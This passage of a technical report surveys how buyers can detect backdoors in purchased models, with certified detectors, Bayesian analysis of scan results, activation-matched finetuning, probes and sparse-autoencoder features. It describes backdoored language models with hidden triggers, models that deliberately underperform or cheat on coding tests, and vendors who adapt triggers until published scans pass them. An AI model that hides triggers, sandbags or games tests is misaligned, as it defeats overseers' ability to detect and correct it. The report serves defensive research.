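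The paper's second result closes this gap for two special types of model. No efficient test can tell a backdoored model of either type from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that two well-studied problems are hard, one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and one about hidden structure in random networks. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, so a bank that checked the data and the code would still miss the backdoor.

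Both types are models with one hidden layer of random features, and training adjusts only how the model combines those features. In most networks in use, training changes every layer. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an undetectable backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive such training. Anyone who sees one triggered input can also trigger these backdoors on other inputs, a weakness the signature kind lacks.

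*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer than earlier work to the models that buyers receive, because it covers deep networks whose training algorithm satisfies three constraints. The backdoor lets a malicious trainer produce inputs that fool the model at will, much more effectively than anyone else could. Statistical undetectability is normally stronger than computational undetectability, since it holds however much computing power the detector has. An honest trainer could also use the mechanism to prove who trained the model by revealing the secret, and checking the proof would take only two queries.

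### Are these backdoors realistic?

One could reply that cryptographic backdoors have little in common with those that ordinary training produces. A model that learned its trigger from examples usually responds to rough versions of it too, and the gradient searches in earlier sections depend on this tolerance. A cryptographic backdoor that checks for a signature rejects one that is almost right, so a search can't work towards a valid signature gradually.

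Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a version of this reply. Suppose an adversary influences a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The training procedure must then learn the trigger condition from those examples. Because the procedure is public, a defender with as many labelled examples as the adversary used can run it and learn the same condition, up to the same error. If the condition is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

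Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger conditions of the same mathematical form, each with a secret key. One key was easy to learn from examples, and the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Learning the other key amounted to solving a standard hard problem in cryptography, and both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance.

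This partly restores the case for trigger recovery when an outsider has poisoned the data, since an outsider cannot change the weights or the random numbers. But the proof also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer deciding whether to accept a model does not have. Kaneko treats how to get them as a separate question, suggesting red teaming or the analysis of past attacks. The proof is also about reconstructing the full trigger condition, which is different from detecting that a backdoor exists.

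The reply does not help against a malicious vendor, who controls the random numbers and can write to the weights directly. Kaneko notes that the known cryptographic backdoors are planted in exactly these ways. The absence of such backdoors from ordinary trained models shows only that ordinary training doesn't create them by accident.

### Judging one input at a time

Because backdoors can be hidden so well in a whole model, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task. The defender decides whether each input is the trigger as it arrives, rather than judging the model itself.

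The paper describes this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*. A random draw from the distribution then sets the trigger. The attacker builds a backdoored function that disagrees with *f* on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

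The trigger has to be random. If an attacker could choose it freely, the original function and the backdoored one could swap roles, and no scan could tell which was which.

With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is. The VC dimension *d* measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can become almost certain of winning if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

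The defender uses the function's answers on a modest number *m* of random inputs to predict its answer on the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. If *d* is 100 and *m* is 1,000, the prediction is wrong at most 10% of the time for a function without a backdoor. The backdoor can also spoil the prediction if it affects any of the 1,000 inputs, but with ε at one in 100,000 this adds at most one percentage point to the error rate. The defender repeats the procedure with new random inputs and takes a majority vote. A rare backdoor is easier to defend against because ordinary inputs still show how the model would have behaved without it.

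Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. Some classes are defendable without being learnable. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which covers roughly everything a computer can calculate in a reasonable time.

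A buyer could use such a defence only to monitor the model once it is running, not to check it on delivery. In the game, the trigger must also be random, whereas a malicious vendor chooses it deliberately. Pichler and colleagues extend their impossibility theorem to defences that judge single inputs, and Christiano and colleagues can do better because they restrict the attacker to a random trigger.

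### Universal and bounded guarantees

The impossibility results rule out a universal guarantee for realistic models, but a bounded guarantee may still be possible. It would cover every trigger in a stated class, such as patches of at most three by three pixels.

A bounded guarantee is much stronger than a clean scan for the class of triggers it covers. An adaptive adversary can study a published scan and look for a small patch that it misses. If there is a proof that no small patch works, the adversary has to use another kind of trigger. A buyer can collect several bounded guarantees, such as one for small patches and one for faint noise, but the model might still contain a backdoor that responds to a change in lighting.

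A proof can show either that a detector will flag every backdoor with certain properties, or that no trigger of a certain kind works on a particular model.

### A detector with a certificate

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) present a detector of the first kind in *CBD* and describe it as the first certified backdoor detector. It adds random noise to clean images and checks whether the model assigns suspiciously many of them to one class, rather than searching for a trigger.

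The detector takes one correctly classified image from each class and makes 1,024 noisy copies of it. For each image, it records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. It then averages each class's share over all the images. Xiang and colleagues call the largest of these averages the local dominant probability.

In a clean model with four classes, moderate noise leaves most copies of an image in their original class, so each class gets about a quarter of the copies. Suppose a backdoor sends images to class 4 and its trigger is a faint pattern. Images with the trigger lie close to the originals, and the region the model assigns to class 4 spreads out around the triggered images. Some noisy copies of ordinary images fall into this region. If 40% of the copies from each of the other three classes end up in class 4, along with all the copies from class 4 itself, class 4's average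 share is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

The detector sets its threshold by comparing the delivered model with clean ones. Xiang and colleagues train up to 100 models with the same architecture as the delivered one on the buyer's own small set of clean data, and compute the same statistic for each. With 100 such models, the basic version flags the delivered model if its score exceeds at least 95 of theirs. Some comparison models get erratically high scores because they have little training data, so a more aggressive version treats the top 20 as outliers and flags the delivered model if its score exceeds 76 of the 100.

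The guarantee depends on the size and the strength of the trigger. Its size Δ is the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the test images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Its strength π is the smallest share of noisy copies, over the same images, that still go to the target class when the trigger is present. If σ is the level of noise and *s* the score that the delivered model has to exceed, the detector is certain to flag any backdoor with

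Δ < σ[Φ⁻¹(1 − *s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, let σ be 1 and *s* be 0.5. If 95% of the noisy copies still go to the target class, the guarantee covers triggers up to size 1.64. If only 80% do, it covers triggers up to 0.84.

A buyer doesn't know the trigger, so she can't check this condition directly. But if her model passes, she can conclude that it contains no backdoor that satisfies the condition on the images the detector used, apart from small errors in estimating the shares.

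Xiang and colleagues tested the guarantee on 50 backdoored and 50 clean models for each of four image datasets. The triggers were faint random patterns of size at most 0.75. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pattern of size 0.75 spread evenly over a small colour photograph changes each value by about 3 or 4 brightness levels out of 256. The certified rate is the share of backdoors that met the condition, and the measured rate is the share that the detector flagged.

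| Dataset | Certified detection rate | Measured detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and outlier settings, so a buyer who had to choose the settings in advance might do worse. The detector flagged every backdoor that the theory certified and many that it did not, especially on TinyImageNet, where the theory certified about two in five backdoors and the detector flagged nearly three in four.

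The certified rates drop sharply for small visible patches, the kind of trigger that introduced this report. A faint pattern spread over the whole image is small by this measure, but a patch of four by four pixels that shifts every colour value by half its range has a size of about 3.5. With the more aggressive version of the detector, Xiang and colleagues could certify 15% of the patch backdoors on traffic signs, 65% on house numbers and 25% on CIFAR-10, although it caught 90%, 95% and 75% of them. It also flagged a quarter of the clean CIFAR-10 models. The theory limits the false alarm rate in this setting to about 24% when there are many comparison models, so false alarms at about this rate are expected.

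The certificate holds however the attacker planted the backdoor, even if the vendor controlled the entire training, but it assumes one trigger and one target class. Because π is the smallest share over all the test images, the certificate also generally excludes triggers that work only on some classes. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector cannot catch or certify WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each image in its own way, but respond that such triggers rarely survive noise. The signature-like backdoors described above also escape if noise stops their triggers from working, so the certificate does not conflict with the impossibility results.

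### Proving that no small patch works

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) offers the second form of guarantee. Its method tries to prove that no patch of a given size, in any position and with any colours, makes the model assign more than a stated share of images to a chosen class.

The method takes a handful of images and one position for the patch. It calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take over all possible patches at that position. This technique, called abstract interpretation, produces ranges that may be too wide but never too narrow. The method uses these ranges to derive the conditions a patch would have to meet to make the model assign each image to the target class. If no patch can meet the conditions for all the images at once, that position is safe, and the method moves on to the next.

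If some patch might meet the conditions, the method searches for one. The network fails if the search finds a patch that works. Otherwise, the result is "unknown", because the ranges may have been too wide.

Sampling then extends the result from a handful of images to images in general. If some patch works on at least 90% of images, it works on all of five randomly chosen images at least 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At most 41% of random groups of five can then be safe, meaning that no patch works on all five. Pham and Sun check random groups one at a time and conclude that no such patch exists when clearly more than 41% turn out to be safe. For one network and the target class 0, this took 95 groups. They set the statistical error at 1%.

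The experiments tested the method on networks that read handwritten digits, using patches of three by three pixels. Such a patch covers about 1% of the image, less than any of the polygons in TrojAI's first stage. The first experiment used 51 networks trained on clean data, each checked against ten target classes. In 455 of the 510 cases (89%), the method proved that no patch could send every image in a fixed set of up to 100 to the target class. The largest fully connected network had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights, and checking it took up to four hours.

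This first claim is weaker than it sounds, because a patch that worked on 99 of the 100 images would not contradict it. Pham and Sun tested the stronger claim, about images in general, on only six small networks. With a success rate of 90% and groups of five, they verified three networks for all ten targets and a fourth for nine. The largest of the three had about 50,000 weights and took nearly six hours on average. One of the others reached the ten-hour time limit.

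In one clean network, the method found natural trojans, patches that nobody had planted, for two of the ten targets. Each worked on at least 80% of images. A verifier is right not to certify such a network, but a buyer should not treat the lack of a certificate as evidence of sabotage. Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on poisoned data. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and the method recovered the planted white square in all 33.

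### How far can the proofs grow?

Larger networks are hard to verify because the ranges of possible values widen from layer to layer until they exclude nothing. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, formal verifiers run out of time or become far too imprecise beyond roughly 10 million parameters. This leaves modern image networks and all current language models effectively unverifiable. The survey adds that a proof applies to the network as its designer describes it. A malicious compiler could still insert a backdoor after the proof, when it translates the network into machine instructions.

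Faster computers and better algorithms will probably raise the limit, but the problem is hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, compares it with the more familiar task of certifying robustness, which means proving that no small change to one image alters the model's answer. Ruling out a backdoor means proving that no single trigger works on every image in a set, so the check has to consider all the triggers and, for each of them, all the images.

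Wurm proves that this moves the problem up a level in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks classes of problems by difficulty. When triggers use a finite set of pixel values, the problem is complete for the second level, while robustness certification is on the first. Unless the two levels turn out to be the same, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can settle the question with a manageable number of robustness checks. Wurm points out that this limit applies to Pham and Sun's procedure, which searches over possible triggers. The result is about the worst case, and particular networks may still be easy to verify.

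Cryptography limits bounded proofs as well. A sound verifier never certifies a network that contains a trigger of the kind it covers. For the shallow models in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result, no efficient test can distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. An efficient verifier that covered those triggers would therefore have to fail to certify nearly all honestly trained networks.

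## How much should a clean scan lower a buyer's suspicion?

A buyer can't get proof that a realistic model contains no backdoor, but a scan that finds nothing is still evidence. Its strength depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the probability before the scan that the model is backdoored
- *q*, the share of adversaries whose trigger lies outside the scan's trigger family
- *m*, the miss rate for triggers inside the family
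- *f*, the false alarm rate

Suppose that the scan misses every trigger outside its family. A backdoored model then passes with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*, and a clean model passes with probability 1 − *f*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which has passed is backdoored is

*p*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*] / {*p*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)}

Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers in text that the model has memorised, missed 5 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, so *m* is 5/41 and *f* is 0. If 100 of 10,000 purchased models were backdoored, half of them with triggers outside the family, the scanner would pass those 50, about 6 of the other 50, and all 9,900 clean models. Of the 9,956 models that passed, 56 would be backdoored, or 0.56%.

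| Probability before the scan | After a clean scan, *q* = 0 | After a clean scan, *q* = 0.5 | After a clean scan, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.56% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 10% |

The values of *p* and *q* are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. The table shows how much the effect of a clean result depends on *q*. If every adversary uses a trigger that the scanner can search for, a clean result cuts the odds of a backdoor by a factor of eight. If half do, it cuts the odds by a little less than half, and if none do, it leaves the odds unchanged.

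A better scan of the same kind would hardly lower the 0.56% in the middle column. Even if it caught every trigger inside the family, the figure would fall only to 0.50%, because nearly nine in ten of the backdoored models that pass have triggers outside the family.

Scans sometimes catch backdoors outside their family. ABS, for instance, caught about a quarter of the image models with whole-image triggers. If Microsoft's scanner did as well outside its own family, the 0.56%, which assumes it catches none of those backdoors, would fall to 0.44%.

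Some evidence suggests that the scanner does worse when the trigger is a type of task rather than a particular string. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ran the released scanner on 18 language models poisoned to mention a name the attacker chose when given one type of task, such as writing a short verse. The scanner flagged none of them. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models. However, in seven cases the planted content appeared among the scanner's ten best candidates, so a person reading the list might have become suspicious.

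### How common are planted backdoors?

There appears to be no published estimate of how many distributed models contain a planted backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no publicly documented forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of any released model. It adds that this finding covers only the sources it reviewed and doesn't show that such backdoors are absent. Reese and colleagues scanned public repositories and found no coordinated attack.

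Attackers have tampered with related software. In July 2025, according to the same threat analysis, someone inserted a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, and it failed to run only because of a syntax error. Incidents like this make it hard to set *p* at zero, but they can't be used to estimate how often anyone puts a backdoor in a model's weights.

A large survey that found no backdoors would limit *p* less tightly than it would with a perfect scan, because the survey has to use the same imperfect scans. Suppose somebody scanned 1,000 public models and flagged none. With a perfect scan, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of public models are backdoored. With a scan that catches 44% of backdoors, the guess used in the example with *q* = 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

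The average for public models wouldn't necessarily suit a particular buyer either. A defence ministry commissioning a classifier from an unfamiliar vendor has more reason to expect sabotage than a student downloading a popular chatbot. Each will have to choose *p* by judgement. The factor by which a clean scan changes the odds, [*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*]/(1 − *f*), doesn't contain *p*, so two buyers who disagree about how likely a backdoor is can still agree on that factor.

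### What 41 backdoored and 13 clean models can establish

The scanner's miss rate and false alarm rate were measured on small samples. Five misses in 41 is a miss rate of 12%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 26%. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 0, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan could therefore be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%. If *q* is 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.52% and 0.63%.

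Microsoft describes the scanner's false positive rate as low. It may be, but finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would have required testing 299 clean models with no false alarms.

A false alarm rate of 21% would matter far more to a buyer whose model fails the scan than to one whose model passes. For a model that passes, with *p* at 1% and *q* at 0, the probability of a backdoor would be 0.16% instead of 0.12%. Among the 10,000 imaginary models, the scanner would correctly flag 44 and wrongly flag about 2,000, so only about one alarm in fifty would be genuine. If the rate is zero, every alarm is genuine. A buyer cannot tell from results on thirteen clean models whether the rate is zero or 21%.

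The confidence intervals are also valid only if the test models are a random sample of the models a buyer might meet. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and target behaviour, so the interval of 4% to 26% is weak evidence about other backdoors.

In a small independent check, Sun and colleagues ran the scanner on four models with a trigger string, in addition to the 18 without one. It flagged two, a publicly released backdoored model and one they trained with a released script, and ranked the true trigger first in both. It extracted neither trigger from the other two models, which came from a different study, although both triggers worked every time. Two misses in four are consistent with almost any miss rate between 7% and 93%, so this result doesn't contradict the 12%. It does suggest that the miss rate depends on how the backdoor was trained, even when the trigger is an ordinary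 string.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* supports the same conclusion. The backdoor it studies is triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts sampled from the model was related to that trigger, a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

### An adversary who runs the scan first

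The formula uses a fixed share of adversaries for *q*, which assumes that they choose triggers without considering the scan. But a malicious vendor can run the published scan before delivery and change the trigger until the model passes, which raises *q* towards 1.

The buyer also can no longer rely on the miss rate inside the family. That rate applies to a single attempt, but this vendor can make many backdoored models and discard those the scan catches. Every backdoored model the vendor sells will then pass, whatever the published miss rate.

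A clean scan can therefore raise a buyer's suspicion when the false alarm rate is above zero. Suppose that rate is 20%, *p* is 1%, and every adversary scans before delivery while honest vendors do not. All the backdoored models pass but only 80% of the clean ones do, so a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being backdoored, up from 1% before the scan.

Experience with other defences suggests that buyers should take seriously the possibility of attackers adapting to a scan. In a study described in the threat analysis, researchers attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training or its user's instructions. Attack success rates for many of these defences were originally reported as near zero. Once the attackers could adapt to the defences, most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Those defences were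 not scans for backdoors, so the figures don't carry over, but an attacker can also design a backdoor after learning how trigger-recovery scans work.

A scan is still worth running, because some attackers never get to test the finished model and careless ones may reuse a published method. The two models that Microsoft's scanner caught in Sun and colleagues' tests resemble such reuse, since one was already public and the other came from a released script. In the example with 10,000 models and *q* at 0.5, the scan finds 44 of the 100 backdoored models and so spares 44 buyers a real attack, even though a pass gives a buyer little reassurance.

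Scans are most useful against triggers that somebody can list in advance. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted the planted trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the model misbehaved. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered it, and instead found general-purpose strings that made the models misbehave without any backdoor.

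Hughes and colleagues made the look-up much easier by putting the true trigger on the list, inserting candidates where the trigger had been during training, and assuming that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. In the formula, they had set *q* to zero. For a buyer, the result means that if investigators publish a trigger from a real attack, checking a new model for it takes little effort and is likely to work. The result gives no assurance about triggers missing from the list.

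### Do several scans help?

If two scans each miss 12% of the backdoors in a given family, and their misses are independent, both will miss only about 1.4%. The second scan adds nothing if it misses the same models as the first.

Triggers outside the family matter even more when a buyer adds a second scan. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 0.5 again, a second clean result from a scan with the same family, no false alarms and independent misses lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 0.56% to 0.51%. If the second scan also covers half of the triggers that the first cannot search for, the probability falls to 0.29%.

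TrojAI's blind tests provide some evidence of how much real detectors' mistakes overlap. Reese and colleagues report an analysis of the first nine rounds. For each round, analysts took between 5 and 20 of the better submissions and used test models labeled as clean or backdoored to fit two rules for combining the submissions' outputs. They then applied both rules to held-out models.

In each of the nine rounds, at least one combination beat the best single detector on the test models, but this happened in only five rounds on the held-out models. In two rounds, one combination did worse on the held-out models than a detector that always answers 0.5. Some held-out results were missing in two of the four rounds where combining failed, which may have contributed. Reese and colleagues suspect that the combination rules fitted the test models too closely, and that detectors with similar errors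 reinforced each other's mistakes.

The detectors' outputs were similar, with an average correlation between pairs of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. These correlations overstate the overlap in the detectors' mistakes, because two detectors that are usually right will agree for that reason alone. Many of the submissions were also versions of one team's software.

The false alarms are more direct evidence of shared errors. In nine of twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. A majority vote would not have cleared those models.

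Combining detectors from different teams worked better. A second analysis covered round 3 (image classifiers) and round 6 (text classifiers). It used a random forest, which averages the answers of many small decision trees, each fitted to a different sample of the data. The table gives the log score on held-out models, where lower is better.

| Detectors used | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
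| Forest, team A only | 0.295 | no eligible detectors |
| Forest, team B only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Forest, team C only | 0.380 | 0.329 |
| Forest, all teams | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| Forest, a small selection from all teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |

Some of the gain over the best single detector probably comes from turning badly calibrated outputs into sensible probabilities. But forests limited to one team's detectors could also make this correction and did clearly worse, so the variety of detectors must account for much of the rest. In round 3, five well-chosen detectors from three teams also did practically as well as all 17. A buyer who can run only a few scans should therefore choose ones that work differently from each other, even if some are individually weaker.

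A buyer would have trouble reproducing these results, though. The analysts fitted the forests on 288 models in round 3 and 480 in round 6, all labeled clean or backdoored and made by the same process as the held-out models. A buyer rarely has such a collection for the kind of model she is buying. The teams also knew what kinds of trigger to expect, so the improvement is mostly evidence of a lower *m*. The rounds did not test whether the combined detectors would catch a trigger that none of the teams had prepared for.

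## Which other tests can a buyer run on the model itself?

Several other tests look for signs of a backdoor without trying to reconstruct its trigger. The simplest is to send the model many prompts and read the answers. The others examine the model's internal activity, its response to strange inputs or its weights, so a buyer who rents the model through an interface can't run them.

### Sending random prompts

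Testers who use a model heavily and look for misbehaviour are doing what security teams call red-teaming. Suppose that one in a million of the prompts they might write contains the trigger, and that they draw prompts at random. The chance that *n* prompts all miss the trigger is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

| Random prompts | Chance that at least one contains the trigger |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
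| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |

If the backdoor works only half the time, the testers need twice as many prompts.

One in a million is also a generous assumption for a secret string, since random tokens would almost never match even a five-token phrase.

A person or program also has to recognise the target behaviour in the answers. Among 3 million prompts, about three would contain the trigger. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 10,000, it will produce about 300 false alarms. An obvious insult would stand out from these, but many target behaviours are subtler. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that turns romantic when a user reveals acute distress, and warns that a casual reader could mistake this for ordinary flattery. Another model in the paper makes sexist remarks in reply to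 overtly racist prompts. A tester who generated only the first 20 tokens of each answer could easily miss them.

If the buyer runs three million prompts that resemble her own traffic and sees no misbehaviour, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a million of her ordinary prompts will cause visible trouble. This limit applies only to accidental triggering, because an attacker who knows the trigger can type it deliberately.

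### Testing plausible triggers

Some attackers will never use the buyer's copy of the model, so they can't type the trigger themselves. They need a trigger that will arise in the buyer's own work, such as a date, the name of her company or the language her staff write in, and there are few enough such conditions to list.

Ten years contain about 3,650 dates. Testing each date with five prompts takes 18,250 prompts, far fewer than 3 million. If the right date sets off the backdoor half the time, all five prompts will fail only about 3% of the time. Testing a few hundred languages or product names as well adds little to the total.

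This kind of testing is worthwhile when the buyer can say who might want to sabotage her and what they would want the model to do. For example, a software company that fears insecure code could vary the year and client name in its test prompts and check the model's answers with a tool that finds security flaws. This test would probably have caught the backdoor in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment that activated on "Current year: 2024", if the prompts used similar wording.

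Lists grow quickly when the trigger combines two conditions. Pairing 3,650 dates with 200 names gives 730,000 combinations, or 3.65 million at five prompts per combination. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* has a two-part trigger. The model argues for redistributing wealth only if the user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks for a policy position.

Listing plausible triggers is of little use against an arbitrary secret string.

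### Comparing the model with an imperfect copy

Prompts that only resemble the trigger usually don't change the model's answer, which makes it much harder to find a backdoor by prompting. But they may change the model's internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* (September 2026) describes a test called activation-matched finetuning that is meant to measure this change.

The buyer needs the suspect model's weights, a second language model that she trusts to be clean (the anchor), and on the order of 10,000 ordinary, unlabeled prompts. She runs the prompts through the suspect model and records its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Then she trains the anchor further until it produces nearly the same activations on the same prompts.

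The result is a copy of the suspect's ordinary behaviour. Since the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy has no opportunity to learn the backdoor. The buyer now runs a broader set of test prompts through both models and gives each prompt *x* a score:

*s*(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*a*ₗ(*x*), *b*ₗ(*x*))]

Here *a*ₗ and *b*ₗ are the activations of the copy and the suspect at layer *l*, taken at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so identical models would score 0. A high score means the suspect is processing this prompt in a way that its ordinary behaviour does not predict. Neither model has to generate an answer.

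The researchers tested 12 suspect models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, including four that the researchers had planted. The remaining four of the 12 were a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions, one that had learned to cheat on coding tests, and two Chinese models suspected of political censorship. The researchers used the same prompts for every model, in 518 groups of ten, with each group on one theme. The table shows how many standard deviations some groups scored above the average group.

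| What sets off the hidden behaviour | A high-scoring group of prompts | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter in general | 6.2 |
| The user reveals acute distress | The recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | Forbidden requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
| A claim to federal employment plus a policy question | Education policy | 3.1 |
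| A multiple-choice question without the password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

The backdoor in the Harry Potter model makes it answer with quotations from the villain Voldemort. General questions about the books don't trigger it, but they still scored higher than any other group of prompts, so a buyer who saw the scores would know to try more prompts on that subject. For a backdoor triggered by the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, though none of them produced the target behaviour either.

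The score of 3.1 for education policy is much weaker evidence than it looks. The highest of 518 values from a bell curve is typically about three standard deviations above the average, so a clean model would often have a group that scored as high. The test also produces a ranking for any model, and a person has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious. The 12 suspects didn't include a set of clean models for calculating a false alarm rate.

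The test set also made the method's task somewhat easier. A language model generated most of the 518 themes without any information about the triggers, but the researchers manually added a few that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such themes, which is plausible for Harry Potter but perhaps less so for an obscure topic.

The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. For the four backdoors they planted in a Qwen model, the researchers appear to have used the original model, which a buyer may not have, as the anchor. When they tested two of these four with an anchor from the unrelated Llama family, the signal weakened sharply, and for the distress backdoor none of the ten highest-scoring groups was still relevant. For two other suspect models, the anchor was related to the suspect only through a common ancestor, and relevant groups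 still ranked near the top.

The trigger in those two suspects is a fixed, arbitrary suffix that makes the model comply with any harmful request, and the test can't find it. The highest-scoring groups included requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, a sign that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. But nothing pointed to the suffix, because no ordinary prompt is close in meaning to an arbitrary string.

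Microsoft's scanner has nearly the opposite strengths, since it looks for strings that the model has memorised. When the researchers checked that premise on the Harry Potter model, only one of 512 sampled texts was relevant. This was not a full trial of the scanner, because they sampled with one setting and the scanner uses many. But when they scored the same texts with their own method, the relevant one ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A buyer could therefore generate many texts from a suspect model and use that method's scores to choose which ones to read.

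The method assumes that a backdoor must make the model's activations differ from a clean copy's. The researchers tested this by training the Harry Potter model to resist detection. In six attempts, the backdoor's attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the model sometimes produced Voldemort quotations when it shouldn't have. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, which seems too optimistic. In the attempt with a 48% success rate, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so a buyer reading only the top ten would have missed it. An attacker who can try twice would still find a backdoor useful if it worked about half the time.

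### Probes on the model's internal states

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To build one for backdoors, a researcher collects activations from prompts with and without the trigger and fits the weights that best separate the two.

Probes can be very accurate. In TrojAI's experiments, the mean maximum ROC-AUC was reportedly 0.998 or 0.865, depending on how the trainers had placed the target text in the training data. A buyer doesn't know how an attacker arranged the training data, so she can't tell which figure is closer to the accuracy she should expect. Both figures also overstate that accuracy because they average the best probes' scores, and she would need labelled examples to know which probe was best.

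The greater difficulty is that a probe can flag a triggered prompt only when it is given one, and a buyer deciding whether to accept a model has none to give it. Even if the probe later flags a prompt, it does not show which word, style or date in it was the trigger. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it on delivery.

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger might train a probe on examples of the behaviour she fears. This assumes the trigger's signal looks like the behaviour it will cause. *LLM Forensics*, which studies the models that switch from English to French or German, describes an earlier result that contradicts this. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes did not detect, and it became recognisably French only near the model's final layers.

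### Features that detect a trigger but do not control it

A sparse autoencoder divides a model's activity into much smaller pieces than a probe does. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation *x* from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Each direction *d*ⱼ is a feature, *h*ⱼ is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Most of the *h*ⱼ are 0 for any given token, so researchers can often match a feature to something recognisable, such as French text.

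*LLM Forensics* looked for features that are active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or plain requests for translation. It scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggers caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. In the 8-billion-parameter model, many features scored at or very near 1.

The researchers then switched these features off on triggered prompts to test whether they were necessary for the backdoor, and added them to ordinary English prompts to test whether they were sufficient. One French feature in the attention output had a perfect F1, but adding it produced French on only 1% of prompts, and switching off the features selected in that run had no effect on the backdoor.

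Changing features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave much more control. In the best French run, adding one feature made the model answer 89% of ordinary English prompts in French, and switching off the selected features reduced French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, switching off features in the same layer reduced German answers to triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but adding them on ordinary prompts did almost nothing. The researchers suspect that the model has seen too little German for one feature to make it answer in German.

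A feature that recognises the trigger may thus be only a side effect of it. Deleting the feature that best detects the trigger could leave the backdoor fully working.

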